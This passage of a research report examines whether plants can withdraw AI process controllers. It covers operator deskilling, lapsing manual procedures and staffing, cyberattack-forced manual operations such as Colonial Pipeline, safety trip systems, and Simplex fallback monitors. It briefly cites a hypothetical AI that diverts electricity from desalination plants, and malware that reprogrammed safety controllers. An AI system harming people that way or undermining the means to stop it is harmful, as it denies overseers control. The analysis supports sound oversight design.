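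### Why a better controller can leave weaker operators

Bainbridge ended her discussion of training with the thought that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need anyone, may need the most spending on operator training. Gan and Gan used an economic model to show why an organisation might do the reverse. Their organisation has to catch errors in its work and can rely on an automated checker, on human expertise or on both. Let m be the probability of missing an error while the checker works, K the amount of human skill, and G the precision of the checker. Under most of the conditions they consider,

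∂²m/∂K∂G > 0

More human skill reduces m, but this inequality means it does so by less when the checker is better. The last hour of human practice is then no longer worthwhile, so the organisation cuts it. In one numerical illustration, improving the checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the better checker catches 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for the one with the worse checker.

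The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and choose it anyway, because it lowers their total expected cost. Complacency would presumably make the loss worse. Once the checker fails, the gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods, because the organisation starts rebuilding skill straight away. But training takes time. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, a team whose skill must never fall below 1 has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

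An out-of-practice team can also compensate by accepting more false alarms. Accepting them in 20% of cases instead of 5% raises the weaker organisation's detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%. In a control room, that would mean slowing or stopping the process on weaker signs of trouble, which would reduce output.

The percentages are illustrative, and the model covers only spotting errors, which is one part of an operator's job. Its main result also depends on people contributing something while the automation works. If operators matter only when the controller fails, making it more precise doesn't reduce the value of their skill, but making it fail less often does, and companies that buy controllers usually want both.

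Some evidence from medicine fits the prediction. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often doctors at several centres found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, during colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without the AI fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This was an observational study, and Gan and Gan caution that it doesn't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions. Doctors who knew they would have the AI back that afternoon might have looked less carefully, or the patients examined without it might have had fewer adenomas to find. Tsim and colleagues cite the study as an example of deskilling, which is plausible, but the observational design can't establish it.

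### From cockpits and clinics to control rooms

How far the findings about pilots apply to a plant depends on what running it by hand involves. An operator on the Yokkaichi column adjusts a valve and then has about 15 minutes before the next adjustment. Moving the valve takes almost no dexterity, but it is hard to judge how far each valve should go and what the liquid level will do next while the supply of waste heat keeps changing. That pilots retain the physical skill of flying is therefore little reassurance here. The operator's job is closer to navigating without the computer, which only one pilot in 16 did without a mistake.

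Pilots probably also have more practice at manual control than operators of AI-controlled plants. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off. An operator may not have moved the valves once on a column that has run under AI for a year.

Other differences make the plant operator's task easier than the pilot's. A pilot must act within seconds of a stall warning, whereas an operator has minutes to respond on many columns. The operator can also look back at trend charts and ask a colleague. In the simulator, Casner and colleagues had told the copilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions, which made the test harsher than a real flight or a normal shift.

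The colonoscopy results bear on monitoring, because a doctor looking for growths on a video is doing something like an operator watching for a developing fault. Detection rates don't measure how steadily an operator could hold a temperature by hand.

None of these studies followed operators who worked under an AI controller. The student experiments on simulated plants are closer to the subject, but those students had never run a plant for years and then stopped. We have good reason to expect σ by hand to rise after a long period under AI, but none of these studies measured how much or how soon.

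### When operators need more room than they used to

Even a moderate loss of skill increases the performance lost when operators take over from the AI. In the example with a limit of 100 degrees, the AI runs at 98, and practised operators with a σ of 3 need to run at 94. If several years with little practice raise their σ to 4, they have to run at 100 − 2 × 4 = 92 to keep the same back-off of two standard deviations. Removing the AI then lowers the operating temperature by six degrees instead of four, even though the AI has not improved.

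If each degree is worth v dollars an hour and the plant keeps k standard deviations of back-off, the output lost during a hand-back is

cost per hour = v·k·(σ by hand − σ under AI)

With v at $500 and k at 2, the cost rises from $2,000 to $3,000 an hour, or from $48,000 to $72,000 a day. At 0.1 degrees a minute, the AI also takes an hour to lower the set-point to 92 degrees, compared with 40 minutes to lower it to 94.

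| Operators | σ by hand | Safe set-point by hand | Cost per hour | Time above the limit if they run at 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In practice | 3 | 94 | $2,000 | 2.3% |
| Out of practice | 4 | 92 | $3,000 | 6.7% |
| Never practised (an assumed figure) | 5 | 90 | $4,000 | 11.5% |

The last column matters because operators may not know how much skill they have lost. A crew that remembers running the process safely at 94 will probably go back to 94. With a σ of 4, the temperature is above the limit for about 48 minutes of a 12-hour shift, compared with 16 minutes when they were in practice. A company that relies on a procedure from before the AI arrived would make the same mistake, since its set-point suited the old crew.

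In the formula, withdrawing the AI costs more when the AI improves, just as it does when the operators get worse. If a new version lowers the AI's σ from 1 to 0.5 and the plant raises the set-point to 99, withdrawal costs another $500 an hour, but the plant also earns an extra $500 an hour while the AI runs. If the operators' σ rises by half a degree instead, withdrawal still costs another $500 an hour, but the plant earns nothing extra.

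The higher cost changes what staff should do about a suspected fault. Suppose a faulty controller would do $1 million of harm, and checking it means running the plant by hand for a day. Taking the AI out is worthwhile if the probability of a fault exceeds 4.8% with practised operators, or 7.2% with operators who are out of practice. A few years earlier, a 6% probability would have justified taking the AI out, but now the staff should leave it running.

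They then miss a day of practice, which may raise σ slightly before the next suspicion. A day of running the plant by hand has the opposite effect. If σ fell from 4 to 3.5 over that day, the next hand-back would cost $500 an hour less.

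## What happens to manual procedures and staffing, and what have forced returns to manual work shown?

Even a well-practised operator needs up-to-date instructions, working gauges and enough colleagues to run a column by hand. The company has to provide all three, and it can stop doing so without ever deciding that the plant should depend on its AI controller. Research on industrial accidents explains how this could happen. Cyberattacks provide some evidence of the consequences, because they have suddenly deprived several large companies of their control or business computers. Some of these companies carried on by hand, while others stopped for days or weeks.

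### How the manual option lapses

Written procedures for manual operation are probably the easiest thing to neglect. Suppose a plant's procedure gives a temperature setting of 94 degrees, and the AI controller now holds it at 98 with different alarm settings. Engineers normally review procedures when they change equipment. But retraining a controller or changing its target leaves the physical equipment the same, so engineers may not think to review a procedure that nobody has opened for three years.

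Written procedures are incomplete even when they are new. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of industrial safety research at Denmark's Risø laboratory. He points out that instruction writers can't foresee every local condition, and often consider one task at a time when operators have several to do at once. Workers never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. Researchers have repeatedly found that even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions.

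A manual procedure is partly written down and partly in the habits of the people who use it, so when they leave, their successors have only the written part.

The equipment for manual work also needs maintenance. Local gauges on pipes and vessels show readings without a computer, and handwheels let people turn valves by hand, but gauges become inaccurate and handwheels seize up. A maintenance planner with a limited budget will fix a leaking pump, which costs the plant money every hour, rather than a seized handwheel, which costs nothing while the AI controller is working.

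A plant could pass a one-day test of manual running with too few staff to keep it up. Suppose a unit needs four operators on duty with the AI and six without it. Keeping four on duty around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or 42 hours each for a staff of 16. On the day the AI stops, the manager can phone people at home and find six. To keep six on duty for a month, the same 16 people would each have to work 63 hours a week.

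Britain's Health and Safety Executive published a method for assessing crew sizes in 2001, when chemical companies were cutting their crews. Assessors use it to check whether a crew could detect, diagnose and recover from particular emergencies. A company that looks only at how busy its operators are on a normal night will probably conclude that a smaller crew is enough, especially if an AI controller is doing most of the work.

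Retirement can take away the remaining knowledge even if a plant cuts no jobs. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy writes in POWER that experienced operators in the energy industry are retiring faster than they can pass on their expertise. A new site may have little manual capability from the start. The three Yggdrasil platforms are more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast. Two will normally be unmanned, and the owner hopes to leave the third without people for periods too. When no one is on board, a worker may have to fly out by helicopter to turn a handwheel.

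These weaknesses add up. Suppose that on a given night there is a 90% chance that the gauges work and the same chance that the valves turn. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance each that the procedure is current, that enough people are on shift, and that one of them has done the job before. Each department could truthfully report that its own part was in fairly good shape, but if the five are independent, the chance that all of them are in order is only 41%. That chance rises if the problems tend to occur on the same nights, up to a maximum of 80%.

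The CISA guidance lists "AI dependency" among the risks of putting AI into industrial control. Operators may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills to run equipment manually. For this risk, the guidance's table refers readers only to the advice on educating staff. Education may help with the skills, but it can't repair seized valves or fill vacant night-shift posts.

### Why no one has to decide on it

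Rasmussen's explanation of industrial accidents fits this pattern well. He pictures a workplace as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, and the work becomes too much for the staff beyond the second. The third separates acceptable performance from error and accident. People constantly try out small changes, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules. But management pushes for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, so activity as a whole tends to drift towards the third boundary.

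One of Rasmussen's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate people had dealt with the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each tried to save money or time in their own area, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. He argues that once decisions like these have made an accident possible, a normal variation in somebody's behaviour can cause it. If that mistake hadn't happened, another would probably have had the same result later.

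Backups are especially vulnerable to this drift. When a plant has several layers of protection, damage to one has no immediate, visible effect. Rasmussen therefore expects such layers to deteriorate over time when cost pressure dominates. The ability to run the plant manually is a backup of this kind, since losing it doesn't affect production until the plant needs it.

An AI controller may also remove a check on the drift. Normally, as a manager keeps cutting posts, the workload of the remaining staff approaches an unacceptable level, and they complain or leave. If an AI controls the valves, cutting a post may not make anyone busier on an ordinary night. The operators then have little reason to complain until the AI stops and they have to do all the extra work at once.

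Rasmussen thought that safety culture campaigns could counter the drift, but only for as long as they were kept up. A plant that tested manual operation enthusiastically in the AI's first year could still lose the ability to run manually by the fifth.

Rasmussen's account is limited as evidence because he based it partly on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which can't show how many companies drifted in the same way but stopped in time. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduces the behaviour he described. This shows that his ideas are consistent with each other, but not that real plants behave that way, since the simulation was built from his theory. Rasmussen was also writing about safety in general, so applying his account to manual operation under an AI controller is a reasonable inference, but nobody has tested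 it.

### Ukraine's substations

The quickest return to manual work was in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, hackers disconnected substations at three regional electricity distribution companies within half an hour, and more than 225,000 people lost power, according to NDTV. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the attack disconnected 30 substations for three hours at one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo.

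The companies normally operated their substations through SCADA, a central system for monitoring and controlling distant equipment. When they could no longer rely on it, field staff went to the substations, switched them to manual and closed the breakers, the large switches that connect the power lines, by hand. All service was back within three to six hours, according to SANS, an American cybersecurity training organisation.

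Old equipment made manual recovery possible. The attack had wrecked some of the digital controls needed for a remote restart, but the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era (Behr and Sobczak, 2016, *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense*). A modernisation programme might well have removed these manual controls as obsolete.

Manual restoration also required staff. Sending two workers to each of Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations would have required 60 people on a December evening, not counting coordinators. SANS praised the restoration but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

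Customers had power back within an evening, but more than two months later the companies were still running under constrained operations. Their staff had to manage with reduced facilities for the rest of the winter.

Closing breakers is also one of the easier kinds of manual work. A breaker is either open or closed, and it normally stays where the worker leaves it. On the Yokkaichi column, an operator who took over for the same six hours would have to adjust the valves about 24 times, judging each time how far to move them. The Ukrainian recovery is good evidence that a company needs people who can reach the controls, but much weaker evidence on whether those people could keep an unsteady process stable all night.

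### The pipeline that waited for its computers

Colonial Pipeline had more trouble finding people who could do the work. It has more than 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline in the southern and eastern United States. On Friday 7 May 2021, the company discovered that ransomware, software that locks computers until the victim pays, had hit its business systems. An operations supervisor halted the pipeline in case the malware spread to the computers that controlled it. The shutdown disrupted fuel deliveries until the following Wednesday afternoon, and many petrol stations on the East Coast ran dry.

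Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that many of the older workers who knew how to operate the system manually had been retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. BIC Magazine, an industry publication, goes further and says those workers were "mostly retired or deceased". Colonial ran some segments by hand, but its executives decided that paying the ransom and restarting with the computerised controls would be faster.

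The whole company had about 950 employees, including accountants and lawyers, according to Blount (2021), in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*. That is roughly one for every six miles of pipeline. Even if all of them had known how to work a pump by hand, they would have struggled to cover the system around the clock.

Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom the day after it discovered the attack, which gives a rough idea of how much it wanted its computers back. The pipeline normally moves more than 100 million gallons a day, or about 500 million in five days, so the ransom was less than one cent per gallon of five days' deliveries. The ransom is only a lower limit on what the company expected a longer stoppage to cost. Colonial also paid for the chance to recover business data, and Blount said he had put the country's interests first.

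Even with working pumps, Colonial might not have been able to run the pipeline. Blount said in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing record, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), that the company spent the first week restoring the business systems it needed to restart the pipeline safely. A month after the attack, it was only just getting seven finance systems back. The decryption key it bought from the hackers worked, but not perfectly.

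Blount also told the senators that Colonial took part in every government tabletop exercise it could. In these exercises, people talk through an emergency without touching any equipment. PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, later alleged that the company had failed to prepare and test a communication plan for manual operation at six locations between Louisiana and New Jersey. It said Colonial's "ad-hoc approach" to a manual restart could have put the pipeline's integrity at risk, according to *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, an article by the law firm Vinson & Elkins.

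These were allegations, and even with such a plan, a full manual restart might have been unwise. People at distant pumping stations have to coordinate their actions, and a mistake can burst a pipe. With few experienced workers and an untested plan, waiting for the computers may have been the safest choice that week. If so, the company's mistake was in the decisions over many years that left it with no better choice, as in the earlier illustration of the off switch.

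### Factories that ran on paper

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, refused to pay when ransomware struck in March 2019. The effect on production varied widely across the business. According to the company's updates at the time, its smelters kept running close to normal with more manual work. Output in the division that makes shaped aluminium profiles fell to about half its usual level, then recovered to 70–80% within a week, although the division's building-parts unit was still almost at a standstill.

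Hydro estimated that the first week cost it 300–350 million kroner, or roughly $40 million, mostly from lost sales in the division that makes profiles. Staff worked with pen and paper, and the BBC reported that long-retired workers returned to some plants to help run production lines the old way. Older staff mattered at Hydro, as they did at Colonial, but at Hydro some of them were still available. A company can't count on that for long, because as retired workers age, they may not want to come back for night shifts.

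The smelters probably needed less information than the building-parts unit. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, while a factory that makes window and door systems has to know which customer ordered which shape, length and finish. Without that information, workers who can run the machines by hand may not know what to make next.

A cyberattack on 29 September 2025 disabled the Japanese drinks company Asahi's domestic ordering and shipping systems. Its six Japanese breweries resumed production within days, and staff took orders by phone, fax and hand. The company reported that October beer sales were over 90% of the previous year's, while soft drink sales were only about 60%. Electronic ordering didn't begin to return until December.

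Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its systems at the start of September 2025 to contain a cyberattack. Its factories made no cars for about five weeks, then restarted in stages. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the damage from such attacks, estimated that this one cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, including losses at suppliers and dealers. A car factory has to get thousands of parts to the right vehicles in the right order, which staff could not realistically coordinate by fax.

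### What separated the companies that kept working?

| Company | What people did by hand | What happened to output | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian electricity distributors, 2015 | Closed breakers at substations | All service returned | 3–6 hours, then over two months of constrained operations |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Ran smelters and some production lines with extra manual work | Smelters near normal; profiles at 50%, then 70–80%; building parts almost stopped | First week |
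| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Ran some segments | Main deliveries stopped | About five days |
| Asahi, 2025 | Took and processed orders | Beer sales over 90% of the previous year's in October; soft drinks about 60% | About two months before electronic ordering began to return |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | No car production by hand | Production stopped | About five weeks, then a gradual restart |

The companies that did best still had the equipment and staff for manual work. Ukraine's power companies had manual controls at their substations and field staff who could reach them. Some Hydro plants could call on people who remembered the old methods. Colonial had few such people to run a very long pipeline.

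The amount of information the work required seems at least as important. Workers need to know only a little about each breaker before they close it, and breweries make large batches of a few products. Custom building parts and cars need far more information for each item. Paper can replace a computer for handling a few hundred simple orders, but not for tracking every component on an assembly line.

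Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly because the attacks differed in severity. Jaguar Land Rover's stoppage may have been long partly because it took time to make sure its systems were clean. The comparison also includes only attacks that became public, and few outsiders would hear about a company that switched to paper for a weekend and lost hardly any output.

Colonial and Jaguar Land Rover both shut down equipment or systems that might have kept working, because they feared the attacks would spread. Their stoppages therefore reflect caution as well as the difficulty of manual work.

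### How much do these cases tell us about AI controllers?

These forced returns to manual work show that a fallback needs working equipment, available people and usable information, and that a company can have one of these without the others. They can't show how hard a particular plant would find it to withdraw its AI controller, because these companies had instead lost conventional computer systems, often several at once.

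In some ways, withdrawing an AI controller should be easier, because it leaves more equipment working than the Ukrainian dispatchers had. If only the AI stops at Yokkaichi, the operators still have their screens, alarms and telephones, and can move the two valves from the control room. The sales department can still see its orders.

The process itself may be harder to take over, though. Colonial's pipeline and Asahi's breweries had stopped, so people could choose when and how to restart them. When an operator takes over a column from an AI controller, the column is still running, perhaps at a set-point that only the AI can hold safely. None of the companies had an AI deciding how close the process ran to its limits, so their losses don't include the cost of moving it back from those limits or any damage from not doing so in time.

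Many of the people who took over probably also had fairly recent experience of manual work, because field crews open and close breakers during ordinary maintenance even when the central computers are working. At a plant where an AI has controlled the valves for ten years, staff may have no such routine work to keep their knowledge current.

A visible emergency also brings help. After the Colonial attack, the US government let truck drivers work longer hours and carry more fuel, and Blount could reach many agencies through a single contact at the Department of Energy. A chemical company that withdraws its AI controller because an engineer has doubts about it can't expect the same help, and its customers will want an explanation for late deliveries.

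Colonial's response is some evidence that people will sometimes shut a system down even when they expect heavy losses. The supervisor halted a pipeline that supplied nearly half of the East Coast's fuel without knowing whether its control system was infected. But the company already knew that hackers had got into its network, because they had demanded money. Staff would have much weaker evidence of a subtle fault in an AI controller, and they would have to weigh it against the same kind of losses.

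## Can operators simply stop the plant or drop back to simpler control?

Operators at a hazardous plant can stop it, just as Colonial's supervisor could stop the pipeline. Such plants also have safety instrumented systems, which trip the process regardless of what the AI controller is doing. But these safeguards may not make it easy for a company to stop relying on an AI controller it has doubts about.

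This objection is right for a sudden danger that engineers foresaw. It is weaker when staff merely distrust the controller, because stopping the plant doesn't give them another way to run it. Simpler automation may provide one, but only if it can handle the process and takes over in time.

### How a safety system stops a process

*Functional safety*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a safety instrumented system as having sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and "final elements", such as valves, that bring the process to a safe state.

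In the example with a limit of 100 degrees, the system might have three temperature sensors of its own and trip the process when any two read above 100. A single faulty sensor then can't cause or prevent a stop. To trip the process, the logic cuts the signal that holds the heating valve open, and a spring pushes the valve shut. A power cut has the same effect. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, describes this fail-safe arrangement as common. The AI controller has no connection to that valve, so it can't hold it open.

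IEC 61511 is the international standard for these systems in process plants. In its first edition, IEC (2003) separates them from the basic process control system, which keeps the plant running as intended. Many safety functions work on demand, which means that a broken one is dangerous only if the process or its control also fails. A rough accident rate is therefore

accidents per year = D × P

where D is the number of times a year that the process needs the trip, and P is the probability that the trip then fails. If the process needs it once in ten years and it fails once in 100 attempts, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years.

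This multiplication works only if the two failures are independent. Suppose a share β of the control failures also disables the trip, perhaps because both systems read the same faulty sensor. Then

accidents per year = D × [β + (1 − β) × P]

If 10% of failures are shared (β = 10%), the accident rate rises elevenfold, to about once in 92 years. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, lists preventing such failures first among its reasons for separating control and safety systems. It also notes that integrated control and safety systems are increasingly common, though few plants run both on the same equipment.

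A chemical plant with a sound safety system starts from a much better position than most AI systems, which have nothing comparable. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. In 64 incidents of physical harm, a stop was possible but absent, and in 51 of those the technical means to stop the system were missing.

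An AI controller can still change D, the rate at which the process needs the trip. D may rise if the controller runs the process closer to the limit, or if operators take over there. The IEC advises engineers to normally use different criteria once demands come more than once a year. A company that moves a set-point therefore also has to check the assumptions behind the safety system, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

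The safety system also trips the plant only when a reading goes out of range. If the AI controller slowly corrodes a pipe while every reading stays in range, a person has to notice the problem. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with water in the pipes, according to the official investigation that Perez cites. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

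People can still tamper with a safety system that is separate from the AI controller. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers built it to reprogram the safety controllers, and the plant discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. An AI agent with access to the safety controllers would raise a similar concern, but an AI controller that can only move two valves would not.

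### The risks of stopping and starting again

A plant that has stopped isn't necessarily safe. In October 2002, a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after its owner had shut it down. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the company believed the column was isolated, but steam was leaking through manual valves and heating 1,200 gallons of a dye ingredient inside. The chemical eventually decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers.

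Stopping and restarting are also riskier than steady running, but the usual figures are less reliable than they seem. CSB writes that incidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. It took the figure from a 1995 guidebook, which relied on a 1992 list of large property losses. CSB doesn't say whether the comparison is per hour, and the list leaves out accidents that did little property damage, including some that injured people.

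CSB also cites a "2010 study" for the claim that half of refinery incidents happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The source is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article by two ExxonMobil engineers, who were citing papers from 1998. They add that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time on such operations, which would make them at least nine times as risky per hour as normal operation. But they also count emergencies, such as runaway reactions, as transient operations. The figure therefore probably exaggerates the risk of a planned stop, which is presumably much safer than an emergency.

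In contrast, CSB (2005) reported that only three (8%) of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 happened while continuous equipment was starting up, though those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. If plants spend about 1% of their time starting up (an assumed figure), incidents would still be roughly eight times as frequent per hour during startup as at other times. The evidence consistently indicates that startup is more dangerous than steady running, but it doesn't establish a reliable multiple.

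A stop may only postpone manual work. CSB (2017) warned plants reopening after a hurricane that operators run many automatic systems by hand during start-up. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) notes that continuous plants may start up so rarely that staff have little experience of doing it. An operator who stops a column to avoid running it by hand may therefore have to run it by hand a few days later, when its temperatures and flows are still changing. If a reliable AI controller lengthens the time between stops, the crew gets even less practice at starting up.

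An emergency stop makes the restart harder still. AIChE (2024) warns that the stop may leave valves in different positions than a normal shutdown would, so staff need to check more than they would before a routine start.

Before restarting, the company also has to decide what will control the plant. If it stopped because it suspected the AI controller and has no alternative, it must again decide whether to run the plant on that controller, now with customers waiting. Conitzer discusses a related problem, in which an AI has shut itself down. He thinks turning it back on might make sense after people have studied what happened, but that a hasty restart that only made another shutdown harder would defeat the purpose of the failsafe.

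The W/H threshold from the first section is much higher for a plant that can only stop than for one that can switch to manual control. If a faulty controller would do $10 million of harm, and stopping, checking and restarting the plant would cost $600,000, stopping is worthwhile only when the probability of a fault is above 6%. If practised operators can run the plant by hand during a one-day check, at a cost of $48,000, the threshold falls to 0.48%.

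People may wait longer than this calculation recommends. Perez cites an aviation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required it every time. Most of the other landings presumably ended well, which may have taught the pilots that they could safely ignore the rules.

### Processes that can't afford to stop

Stopping a plant can wreck some equipment. In an aluminium smelter, an electric current keeps baths of molten salt at around 960°C. If the current stays off for more than a few hours, the baths begin to freeze, and restarting a whole line of them can take months. A glass furnace usually runs for ten years or more without a break, because cooling would solidify the glass and could crack the brick lining.

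Operators can put a glass furnace in a safe state by keeping it hot and taking no glass out. The furnace is still running, so something has to control the heating, but a simple controller may well manage that.

Other plants can stop without damage, but their customers can't do without the product for long. Perez reports that a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026. AI didn't cause that shutdown, but Perez also imagines an AI that diverts electricity from desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting that AI wouldn't immediately restore the water, because the plants would take days to recover.

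Such a plant can stop only for as long as its stored output lasts. A city that uses 100,000 cubic metres of water a day and has 150,000 in its reservoirs can go without its treatment works for a day and a half. If checking the controller and restarting the works takes three days, the city will have no water for the last day and a half.

Electricity grids have very little storage by comparison, so other power stations have to replace a lost one almost at once. Suppose a grid has 15% spare capacity. If the grid operator has doubts about the AI controller at a station that supplies 5% of the power, it can stop that station. If stations supplying 40% of the power all use the same controller, it can't stop them all together, even though each has a working emergency stop and each company might correctly tell its regulator that it could shut down safely.

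### Dropping back to a simpler controller

Fallback control can avoid these costs because the process keeps running. A well-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a high-performance controller, a simpler one that engineers can verify, and a monitor that selects which one controls the process. Engineers call the broader approach runtime assurance because the checks take place while the system runs.

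In this design, engineers have to prove that the simple controller works and that the monitor will hand control to it while it can still keep the process within its limits. Switching in time is often the harder requirement to meet. Engineers don't have to prove that the AI controller will always behave well.

In the temperature example, the monitor can't wait until the reading reaches 100, because the process takes time to respond. Suppose the temperature is T and rising at r degrees a minute. The switch takes one minute to have any effect, and full cooling then slows the rise by 0.25 degrees a minute every minute. The temperature peaks at

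T + r + r²/(2 × 0.25) = T + r + 2r²

Here r is the rise during the delay, and 2r² is the rise while the cooling takes effect, which grows with the square of r as a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. The fallback controller can recover only if the result is no higher than 100.

| Temperature when the monitor switches | Peak if it is rising at 1 degree a minute | Fastest rise the fallback can handle |
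|---|---|---|
| 94 | 97 | 1.5 degrees a minute |
| 96 | 99 | About 1.2 degrees a minute |
| 98 | 101 | About 0.8 degrees a minute |

The fallback's recoverable region is the set of temperatures and rates from which it can recover. Before each move by the AI controller, the monitor has to check that the move will keep the process inside this region. At 98 degrees, a disturbance of one degree a minute would be too fast for the fallback to recover from. The company would have to keep a wider back-off, install stronger cooling, or accept that the safety system will sometimes stop the plant instead.

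The AI controller can also crash at any moment, so the process must always be recoverable. But if the monitor is so sensitive that it hands over control every night because of harmless fluctuations, the plant loses much of the benefit of the AI, and engineers will be tempted to relax the threshold.

The monitor and the fallback controller also depend on their sensors. If a frozen sensor shows 96 degrees while the real temperature is 99, the monitor may not switch to the fallback, and even if it did, the fallback would be acting on the wrong temperature.

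### Making the switch smoothly

Even a well-timed switch can upset the process if the two controllers have different outputs for the valves. Suppose the AI holds the temperature at 98 with the cooling valve 62% open, while the fallback PID loop has a set-point of 96. If the idle loop keeps calculating, its integral term accumulates the two-degree error until the loop's output reaches fully open. When the loop takes over, the valve jumps from 62% to 100% and chills the process.

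Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which makes the idle loop follow the actual valve position. If the a term contributes 8 percentage points and the temperature is steady, they set the b term to 54, so the output is 62. The loop then starts from the existing valve position and opens the valve gradually until the temperature reaches 96.

Bumpless transfer works well when staff are removing the AI as a precaution. If the AI has put a valve in a dangerous position, starting smoothly from that position wastes time, and the fallback controller has to move the valve quickly. The monitor therefore has to distinguish a routine switch from an emergency one. If the AI controls several valves, the monitor also has to transfer them in a workable order or all at once, because a PID loop on one valve may work against an AI that still controls another.

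The plant earns less after switching to fallback control. If the temperature's standard deviation is 1 degree under the AI, 2 under the fallback and 3 by hand, the plant can run at 96 degrees under the fallback and keep its usual margin of two standard deviations. At $500 a degree, it loses $1,000 an hour compared with AI control, half what it would lose if practised operators took over. Unlike operators' skills, the fallback doesn't get worse through lack of use, but engineers still have to retune it when the plant changes.

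### Where conventional control never worked

Simplex works only if a simple controller can run the process. Conventional automation had failed on the ENEOS column at Yokkaichi, so a monitor there would have no proven controller to switch to and could only alert an operator.

A fallback can be useful even if it performs worse than the AI. A conventional loop at Yokkaichi might manage an easier task, such as holding the liquid level with plenty of extra steam or at a lower feed rate. Running it for a month would be expensive, but it could give an operator an hour to get ready. Neither Yokogawa nor ENEOS has published a test of such a fallback.

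Perez makes a similar suggestion for hospitals, banks and utilities. He thinks that when an AI fails, they should have to maintain a defined minimum service, such as enough water to keep the supply going, but need not try to restore normal service at once. At a chemical plant, the equivalent might be half the usual output at lower purity, if the plant can sell the product or store and reprocess it.

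If the process is unstable, it may need fast, capable control even at reduced output. The company has to provide for that before building the plant, because retuning a simple controller later won't help if the valves are too slow.

### Would another AI do?

If a second AI can run the plant, the plant doesn't depend on its current AI controller, although it may still depend on AI control. Many reasons for withdrawing a controller concern only that product, such as a bad update or a dispute with its vendor. Switching to a different AI can solve those problems even if no person or PID loop could run the process.

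A backup controller has to differ from the main one in ways that prevent shared errors. A spare copy protects the plant if a computer breaks, but it will make the same mistakes. The IEC calls using different means to perform the same function "diversity", and mentions different physical methods and design approaches as ways to achieve it. Two AI controllers from different vendors can still share errors if they learned from the same simulator. If the simulated cooling valve responds faster than the real one, both controllers may open the real valve too late.

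Suppose each controller has a 5% chance of mishandling a certain kind of upset. If their faults are independent, the chance that both would mishandle it is 0.25%. If both faults come from the simulator, that chance could be as high as 5%, and the second controller would add almost no protection.

Training a replacement also takes data. Records from the past few years show how the process behaves when the current controller holds it near 98 degrees, but they may contain very little about how it behaves at 94 degrees or after valve moves that the controller never makes. Engineers could fill the gap with older records or with tests on the real plant. During the tests, someone would have to move the valves in unfamiliar ways while a suspect controller or an out-of-practice operator ran everything else.

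The Yokkaichi project took about 17 months to reach direct control, including the six-month advisory trial. A second project could be faster because the simulator already exists. But if the company has withdrawn the first AI, operators have to run the column by hand during the replacement's advisory trial, which is the problem the replacement was supposed to solve. If the first AI stays in control during the trial, the company has to trust it for several more months. A company that wants a second AI as a fallback therefore needs to test that AI before it has reason to distrust the first.

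Rushing a restart can be dangerous even with conventional controls. In 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in West Virginia after upgrading its control system and replacing a vessel. A runaway reaction caused an explosion that killed two people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company hadn't tested and calibrated the equipment before restarting or adequately trained operators on the new system.

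A plant may also lose its AI for reasons unrelated to its own operations. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Suppliers also impose pauses themselves. In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on its model Astra, though customers weren't using it yet.

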